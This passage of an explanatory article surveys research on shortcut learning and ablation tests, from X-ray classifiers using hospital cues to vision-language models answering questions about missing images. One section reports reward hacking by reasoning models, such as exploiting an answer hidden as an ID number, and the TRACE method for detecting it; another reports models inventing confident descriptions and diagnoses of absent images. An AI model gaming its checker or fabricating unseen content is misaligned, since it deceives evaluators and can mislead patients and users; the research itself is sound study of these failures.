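The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at those hospitals, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but in all four unequal groups the gap between the two columns was too large to be explained by chance.

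The shortcut inflated the original network's score, but the network had also learned some of the intended skill. When it was tested within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In Indiana it did at least as well as the networks trained on only one hospital, which scored 0.756 and 0.725.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took all their COVID-positive X-rays from one source and all their COVID-negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such a collection. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

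Heatmaps were often bright over the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and these markers looked different in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and nearly all of those swaps had smaller effects.

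### Models trained without labels

Developers now often build on a general model trained on a huge collection of data that isn't labeled for their task. If the general model relies on a shortcut, every model built on it may have the same problem.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that PubMedCLIP, a model that learned by matching medical images with their captions, relied on an accidental cue. They used the model to build a COVID-19 classifier from two sources of X-rays. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and made no mistakes on X-rays from one source, but on those from the other it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19, a rough figure because it comes from only 25 images. A heatmap method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated two positive X-rays as similar because both had writing on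 them.

The original CLIP, which learned from ordinary images and captions, also relied on writing in pictures. A classifier built on it could distinguish eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, partly because pictures of garbage trucks often had a logo in the corner. When researchers put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. The logo barely affected two models that had learned by matching altered versions of the same photograph. In pictures of fish, though, these models responded mainly to the people. One model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a test in which every picture contained a person.

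Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. Text in an image helps a model match it with a caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph helps a model match two versions of the photograph. They also found that a shortcut can sometimes be removed from the general model. After they deleted the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, its accuracy on trucks was 85.0% even with the logo on every picture.

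Another of their examples is a program that looks for defects in factory products by comparing each photograph with pictures of defect-free products. It missed 4% of defects at first and 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The program had relied on fine-grained noise, which the better method smoothed away. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcuts in every defect-finding model it examined, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe their findings as the first of their kind.

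### Answering from part of the input

Ablation tests can also reveal shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. People write thousands of these pairs, and if they often produce a contradiction by adding "not", a model can guess the answer from the second sentence alone. A partial-input test hides the first sentence and checks whether the model still scores above chance.

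According to Geirhos and colleagues, some language models did well on inference datasets by detecting key words. In a related test, the language model BERT had to identify the correct line of argument. The word "not" was enough for it to beat chance, and its score fell to chance when researchers removed such cues from the dataset.

A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain shortcuts. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model might classify this as an implication because the two sentences use the same words. That shortcut depends on comparing both sentences, so hiding one would not expose it. To detect it, a researcher would need pairs like this one, which use the same words with different meanings.

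Several groups have trained models to detect illness from a person's voice. Researchers can check whether such a model relies on accidental cues by removing the speech from the recordings. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that a model could detect Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings from one widely used collection. In *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026), Jouaiti and Ma repeated the test on five other collections. The table gives the results for one of their three ways of representing sound. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

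| Collection | What the model had to identify | Speakers | F1, full recording | F1, silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

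In three of the five collections, models did as well with silence as with speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had models identify where each recording was made, and the high scores confirm that background sound can reveal the location. If patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different rooms, a model could tell the two groups apart by the sound of the room instead of their speech.

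Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Jouaiti and Ma don't report chance levels, and about 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed. A model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so the score of 0.74, for speech and for silence, is a small improvement. The TORGO test set is a fifth of the speakers, which is three people. In MDVR-KCL the model needed the speech, at least with this way of representing sound. The "silent" parts may also contain breathing, which dysarthria can affect.

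Even a clear partial-input result proves only that a cue is available. The model that succeeded on silence was trained on silence, and a model trained on full recordings might use the same cue or the voice. In the horse pictures, the tag was available to both classifiers but only one relied on it, although the comparison is imperfect because the two were trained on different years of the collection. To find out what a particular model uses, researchers have to change the cue, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answers change. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the tag, as did DeGrave and colleagues with the markers.

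### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. If there is an easier way to satisfy the checker than solving the problem, a model may learn to use it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The written reasoning may still look like an honest attempt at the problem.

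*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for such cases called TRACE. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at various points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the checker accepts the answer. They plot this success rate against the percentage of the reasoning completed, and the score is the area under the curve.

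Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time however early the researchers interrupt its reasoning, which gives it a score of 0.9. Another succeeds 10% of the time until it has completed four fifths of its reasoning, and 90% of the time after that, which gives it a score of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The first model hardly needed the reasoning it wrote. Wang and colleagues flag an answer as reward hacking if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

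The researchers tested TRACE on models they had trained with deliberate loopholes. In one set of math problems, the correct answer appeared in the question, disguised as an ID number. To find out which answers depended on that number, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. In one experiment on these problems, TRACE detected the hacking with an F1 score close to 1, while a much larger language model that read the written reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

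TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody knew about. The researchers sorted answers into two groups by their scores and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the ID numbers.

A high score shows that the model could answer early, but not why. The problem may have been easy, or the model may have guessed from a short list of options or remembered the answer. Some models also keep writing long after they have solved a problem, which raises their scores. If a model was already exploiting loopholes before training, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss some cases of exploitation. The loopholes in these experiments were also simpler than many real ones. Wang and colleagues warn against penalizing high scores during training because they expect models would then learn to exploit the loophole only at the end of their reasoning.

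### Finding and removing shortcuts

Heatmaps are useful because a researcher doesn't have to guess the cue in advance. But they show where a model found its evidence, which isn't always enough to tell what the evidence was. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to the size, position or overall coloring of an image. Heatmaps also can't highlight something that is absent.

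A model that relies on an accidental cue can fail when the cue is absent. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to look for the tube and then judge patients without one to be healthy, including the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Data from another hospital might not expose this problem, because doctors elsewhere use chest tubes too. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) ranks several levels of testing, with a random split of one dataset near the bottom, data from another place or time higher, and a deliberate search for failures higher still. DeGrave and colleagues explain why the middle level may not be enough. Their networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, a cue that also worked to some extent in the Spanish data. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19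 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, even though half of it remained at new hospitals.

Developers can also check their data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of cue. These models showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. If such a check finds nothing, the data may still contain cues that no one tested for.

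Bender and colleagues try to remove shortcuts by training on counterexamples. Suppose a classifier has to recognize blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in its training pictures are women. A second program edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier no longer classifies it as blond. Sometimes the edited picture shows a blond man, which reveals that the classifier was relying on sex. A teacher, either a person or another program, labels the picture "blond" because the hair is still blond. The developers add the labeled picture to the training data and retrain the classifier.

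A simpler remedy is to give more weight to the few blond men already in the data. That requires someone to know which cue is the problem, and a handful of pictures can't represent all blond men. Bender and colleagues report that their method outperformed this and other alternatives on five datasets. Their method still depends on a teacher who can recognize the right answer, and people can't easily check thousands of edited pictures. It also can't correct for a cue that the editing program never changes. Developers can't use an ordinary test to decide when the classifier is good enough, because pictures from the same collection contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead take the edits that changed the classifier's answer and measure how often the teacher agrees that the hair changed too.

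## Answering questions about images that were never shown

AI models sometimes use one ability in place of another, usually language in place of sight. Developers usually build vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, by attaching an image-processing component to a language model that has already learned a great deal about the world from text. Such a model may favor a particular answer before it processes the picture. AI researchers call this tendency a language prior. If the favored answer is usually right, the model can score well even if it interprets pictures poorly.

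The problem is older than today's models. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) found that answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time in a popular dataset of questions about photographs. They therefore added similar pictures for which the same questions had different answers.

The simplest check is an ablation test, in which the tester asks the question without the picture. A model that needs the picture to answer should report that none was provided or, if it has to choose an option, score no better than chance.

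### Describing a missing picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty, and counted a response that did neither as a "mirage". On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

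The invented descriptions were detailed. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

In medicine, a failed upload could therefore lead to a false diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal", but it more often named a disease, including emergencies such as heart attacks. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment shows what can happen when software reports an attachment that never arrived. It doesn't show how often a model would invent a diagnosis without that statement. Models noticed missing pictures more often in ordinary chat applications than through the interfaces that programmers use, but the same false statement removed this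 advantage.

OpenAI described a similar test in *Introducing GPT-5* in August 2025. The company removed the pictures from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI's explanation is that models can learn to be overconfident when training rewards them for it.

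Asadi and colleagues later included GPT-5 among the models they tested, and its results were much less reassuring. The two tests are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for one kind of picture, and the prompts were probably worded differently. But a low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

Offering models a way to decline may not stop them from answering. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven smaller models yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture and added "unknown" as a third option. When there was no picture, six of the models almost never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six were able to use the option, since they chose it for about 80% of pictures when the researchers had mixed in heavy random noise.

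### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also measured how often models answered correctly without pictures. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject |
|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Academic questions in 30 subjects |
| Video-MMMU | Academic videos |
| Video-MME | General videos |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology |
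| MicroVQA | Microscope images |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert-level medical questions |

Each model answered every question with the pictures or video frames and again without them, under the same instructions. The researchers divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally highest for the medical ones.

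The instructions for the multiple-choice questions required the model to select an option, so it was not allowed to decline. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model can answer from the text alone. The instructions also named the benchmark. In a separate experiment, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures on both benchmarks tested. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models had learned patterns in the public questions, or some of the questions themselves, during training.

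MMMU-Pro's makers had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. Such filters may fail partly because researchers usually tell the model that there is no picture and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they checked. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

One suggested explanation is that a model told to guess uses only the obvious clues, while a model that behaves as if it had a picture also uses subtler patterns. The difference could also arise because the added instruction told the model to write down its reason, or because a model may put less effort into an answer that is openly a guess. Whatever the cause, a filter that relies on open guessing will miss some of the questions that models can answer from text alone.

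The most extreme result came from a text-only model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new test questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorized the test.

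The model succeeded by studying 100,000 questions from the same source and learning how their wording related to the answers, so its success doesn't mean it is better at radiology. As with the silent voice recordings, the result proves that usable cues exist, but not that the leading models relied on them when they had the X-rays.

### Correcting for chance

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images can be misleading because random guesses are sometimes right. On VQA-RAD, which consists of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 90% with the X-rays and guessed at random without them would still keep 56% of its accuracy.

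Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the improvement from adding them. This is almost inevitable on yes-or-no questions, because guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so pictures can add at most about 50 percentage points.

A fairer measure subtracts chance level from both scores:

corrected share = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

Here A₀ is accuracy without pictures, A₁ is accuracy with them, and c is the chance level. *Mirage* does not include this correction. The calculations below are new but use the paper's published figures.

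On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of questions correctly with pictures and 47.9% (829 of 1,730) without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Asadi and colleagues used four-option questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. Without pictures, the model scored 22.9 points above chance, which is 45% of the 51.0 points above chance it scored with them. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew 68% of the answers with pictures and 31% without them.

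The same calculation is possible for the other models and benchmarks with published counts. Questions in MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA have five options, so chance is 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
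| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

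After the correction, the models still got between a quarter and almost two thirds of their above-chance scores from text alone. That is a serious flaw in the benchmarks, though a smaller one than "70–80%" suggests. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with pictures and lowest without them.

Its published results also conflict with the claim about every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without pictures and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a different run of the experiment.

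### Removing questions that models can answer from text

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without pictures. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with pictures.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
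|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that these models use pictures. When shown the pictures, the models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had answered correctly without pictures. On those questions, GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared, so much of that lead depended on questions that at least one model could answer without the picture.

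Asadi and colleagues report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and ended up within about two points of each other. With only 428 and 514 questions left, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The method also deletes many sound questions, because a model can get a question right by luck. A random guesser misses a four-option question three times in four, so three independent guessers all miss it with probability (3/4)³, or 42%. The method would therefore delete 58% of four-option questions even if all three models guessed at random. It actually deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro. With five options, random guessing by three models would delete 49% of the questions, but the method deleted 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA.

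To estimate how many deletions might be accidental, suppose the three models could answer the same 30% of MMMU-Pro questions from text and guessed the rest at random. Each would score about 47% without pictures, which matches their actual average. B-Clean would delete the 30% for a good reason and another 40% of the questions by accident. Real models don't guess independently, so this is only a rough estimate. Evaluators could reduce accidental deletions by asking each question several times with the options in a different order, since a model is unlikely to guess correctly every time.

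The low scores on MicroVQA need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is about 37 correct answers out of 240, while random guessing would average 48, or 20%. Random guessing would do this badly about one time in 20. But the way B-Clean selects questions also lowers scores. It deletes every question that a model answered correctly from the text alone, so a model that ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

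Gemini 3 Pro's score of 23.2% on the 240 MicroVQA questions that B-Clean kept greatly understates how much the pictures helped it. Based on the published figures, it answered about 717 questions correctly with pictures, of which about 56 were among those 240 and the other 661 were among the 802 that B-Clean deleted. Without pictures, it had answered 335 of the deleted questions correctly and missed the other 467. Even if it got all 335 right again with pictures, it must also have answered at least 326 of the 467, or 70%, correctly with pictures. B-Clean deleted those 467 questions only because another model had answered them correctly without pictures.

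Asadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They warn that a cleaned score is not an absolute measure of ability and applies only to the models used in the cleaning. They add that some questions answerable from text alone may remain. They also say they are not claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

### Removing sound, video and parts of images

The questions in some benchmarks are harder to answer from their text alone than those in others. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 four-option questions that combined text, sound, and pictures or video. Human reviewers had first removed questions whose text gave away the answer.

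The models scored between 64% and 84% with everything available, and between 28% and 38% with only the question and the options. Two models that also appear in the *Mirage* calculations did worse here than on MMMU-Pro without its pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% instead of 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 33% instead of 45%. Chance level was 25% in both cases, so the difference comes from the questions, the instructions or both.

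Kang and colleagues also tested the models with the full text but no sound or pictures. The models scored 9 to 23 points above chance, and the researchers conclude that text explains a minority of the performance. If we correct for chance as before, text accounts on average for about a third of what the models achieved beyond guessing, which supports this conclusion. But the share ranges from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

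A model can also score well in an ablation test for a legitimate reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% with all its inputs and still scored 71% when the pictures and video were removed, leaving sound and text. It wasn't necessarily guessing, since a model may be able to hear that a person in a video is angry without seeing their face. Such a question is a compensatory item by nature, and the right response is to report which kinds of input a model can use to answer it.

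Lan and colleagues show how a partial ablation can mislead in the other direction, by making models seem hardly to need the pictures. Vision-language models convert a picture into a sequence of small units called image tokens. The researchers deleted 75% of these tokens at random and tested four models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. Two models lost only about 3%, and the other two showed no steady decline.

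When the researchers removed the pictures completely, however, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, where chance is 50%. The models therefore needed the pictures, but not most of the tokens. Lan and colleagues point out that the image-processing component mixes information from different parts of a picture before passing the tokens on, so the remaining quarter may still carry information about the rest.

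They avoided this problem by blacking out three quarters of the picture itself. Accuracy on POPE was 76–81%. After correction for chance, the models kept roughly 60–70% of their full-picture performance. Many of these questions evidently require little visual detail. For example, a model that sees part of a kitchen may be able to guess that there is a sink.

Without pictures, the models scored near chance on POPE but 38–51% on A-OKVQA, although the researchers describe accuracy as near chance on all three of their closed-answer benchmarks. If the researchers used A-OKVQA's standard four-option format, chance was 25%, and the models could answer a substantial number of questions from the text alone.

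### Visual knowledge learned from text

A model trained only on text can still correctly state that bananas are yellow and that sinks are found in kitchens. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated where such knowledge comes from. They trained language models on text alone, added an image-processing component, trained the combined system on a limited amount of visual material, and tested it on 16 visual benchmarks. Because they controlled the text, they could measure how each kind of text affected later performance with pictures.

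In one experiment, researchers trained 16 language models of the same size, each on a single kind of text, such as computer code, law or writing about food. They then compared the finished systems on visual tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions. The best ones had learned from text that involves a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or from text that describes the visible world, such as writing about art and food.

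Han and colleagues conclude that language models trained on text learn two separable things that help with vision. One is reasoning, which the model can apply to pictures and which improves steadily as the share of code, mathematics and similar text increases. The other is a basis for perception, which comes from a broad mixture of text. Perception depends more on the image-processing component and on later training with pictures than reasoning does. Text describing the visible world is important, but a small amount provides most of the benefit.

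If this is right, a developer could raise a model's score on a visual benchmark by adding mathematics to its training text, without making it much better at seeing. Someone looking only at the total score could not tell whether the model had improved at mathematics or at seeing.

This study's results suggest that blind guessing works because a model can use general knowledge to judge which answer is plausible and reasoning to eliminate the others. The evidence is indirect, since the models had pictures when they took the tests. The text-only X-ray model in the *Mirage* study learned instead from 100,000 questions in one benchmark. What it learned may be useless on other benchmarks, whereas general knowledge should help with new questions from any source.

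Han and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments, all with the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Small differences between kinds of text could therefore be due to chance.

### Signs inside the model

Removing a picture shows what a model can do without it. It is harder to tell whether a model ignores a picture it has been given, because the answer may look the same either way. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family.

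The researchers first needed examples of answers that depended on the picture and answers that did not. Each model answered questions with and without the pictures. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, the researchers labeled the response given with the picture "mirage-like". If the model had said it could not answer when the picture was missing, they labeled the response given with the picture "non-mirage-like".

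The wording of a question could make these labels easy to predict, so the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes a small change in wording changed the label, which gave them pairs of oppositely labeled responses to nearly the same question about the same picture.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from a model's internal activity. The table gives the results for one type of probe, which used a weighted sum of the values in the model's main stream of activity while the picture was present. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on only the words of the response. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

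| Model | Benchmark | Probe of internal activity | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

Internal activity therefore contains some information about the behavior, but a probe that is right 57–75% of the time is far from reliable. In two of the six cases, the probe was at most three points better than the classifier that used only words.

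A probe that used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture did much better, reaching 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the label depends on what the model wrote without the picture. If the activity reflects that text, the probe could succeed by detecting that the model had declined to answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the text alone. In others it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Removing giveaway questions from a benchmark would deal with the first cause but not the second.

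Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much a question's text helps a model find the right answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer when given the question than when given an empty prompt. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, or about 3.3 times the probability. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question typically lowered the probability of the right answer. Yet mirages were also common on VQA-RAD, and probes detected them best there. The researchers take this as a sign that mirages on VQA-RAD come mainly from imagined pictures, while those on the other benchmarks have mixed causes.

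If a mixture of causes makes mirages harder to detect, separating the questions by cause should improve detection. The researchers tested this by dividing the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions into those a person could answer without the picture and those a person could not, and training a probe on each group. Accuracy stayed at about 58–61%, which counts against a simple version of the idea. They respond that a model may not need the picture for the same questions a person does.

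Ben-Levi and colleagues state that the two causes are still a hypothesis. The labels rest on rules of thumb, and the probes find only correlations. To establish a cause, researchers would have to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change.

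## Expectation overriding what the model sees or hears

A conflict test shows whether a model uses a picture, because the picture contradicts what the model would expect. Suppose a photograph shows a boy's answer to a sum. The right answer is 114, but he has written 110, and the question asks what he wrote. A model that answers 110 has used the picture, while one that answers 114 has relied on arithmetic. If the boy had written 114, both models would have given the same answer, and the test could not have distinguished them. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports that most leading models answered 114 in a case like this.

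### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, adding a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. They also changed optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on 1,392 images, asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

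All five models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. Their average scores on the main test were much lower:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% |
| Parts of logos | 6% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a grid | 22% |
| Chess pieces | 26% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 51% |

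The overall average was 17%, or 11% without the illusions. A model could score 50% on the illusions by always giving the textbook answer, and GPT-4.1 came close to doing that. It answered 92% of the original illusions correctly and 5% of the altered ones, and its combined score of 49% looks like random guessing.

About 76% of all answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. For animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. Models that merely counted badly would have made more varied mistakes.

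Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the details of the image, improved accuracy only slightly. With longer reasoning, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell again. Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its score by only two points, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions.

Removing the background helped more, raising average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cutting the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. The background had evidently strengthened the expectation. But the share of answers that were wrong in some other way rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models also had trouble counting.

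The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count. A model can know that a Go board has 19 lines each way without being able to count them, and it would then fail on a board with 20 lines even if expectation had no effect on what it saw.

### Each model's own expectations

Researchers usually assume in advance what a model will expect. Ma and colleagues found that six models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. They also found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in earlier conflict tests without the picture. A model may get such a question right because it never had the expectation the picture was supposed to contradict.

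ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, each with a four-option question. Each model first answers the questions without the pictures, and these answers are treated as its expectations. The questions it answered correctly are dropped, and the model then answers the rest with the pictures. The benchmark measures how often it repeats its earlier answer.

| Model | Correct with the picture | Repeated its expectation |
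|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |

By these figures, 87% to 90% of each model's errors matched the answer the model expected. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, 33% would have matched. The scores are far higher than those for altered animals and logos, but either the newer models or the different questions could explain the improvement.

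In tests by Ma and colleagues, larger models generally repeated their expectations less often. The rate fell from 63% in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 37% in the largest, and it also fell with size in the other five families, except between the two largest InternVL3 models. These overall results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that larger models don't reliably resist their expectations better, though the conclusion may still hold for some kinds of question.

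As in the earlier study, instructions had little effect. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B to focus on the picture, its rate fell from 43% to 41%. When they asked it to reason step by step, the rate rose to 48%.

### Misleading text in the question

A model can also ignore a picture because the question contains false information. Suppose a picture shows a drone with eight propellers and the question says it has six. A model that answers six has followed the text, while one that answers four has relied on what drones usually look like. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with publicly available weights on 300 sets of questions and pictures with three such competing answers. The table shows five of them.

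| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the text | Followed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

The smallest Qwen3-VL model followed misleading text about as often as it followed its own expectation. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the text much less often, but still followed its expectation in three answers out of ten. A developer who counted both as the same kind of error would miss this difference.

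The figures for expectation may be too high, because the expected answer was always option A. A model that tended to choose the first option would appear to be following its expectations. Some models do have such tendencies. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested chose A more often than E, the last option, although their scoring program also counted unreadable answers as A.

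Lin and colleagues built ContraSense, a set of 4,698 questions about generated pictures of strange things, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. People scored 96%. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60%, compared with 86% on ordinary pictures. The paper appeared in November 2026 but tested only older models (GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025), so the results don't describe current models.

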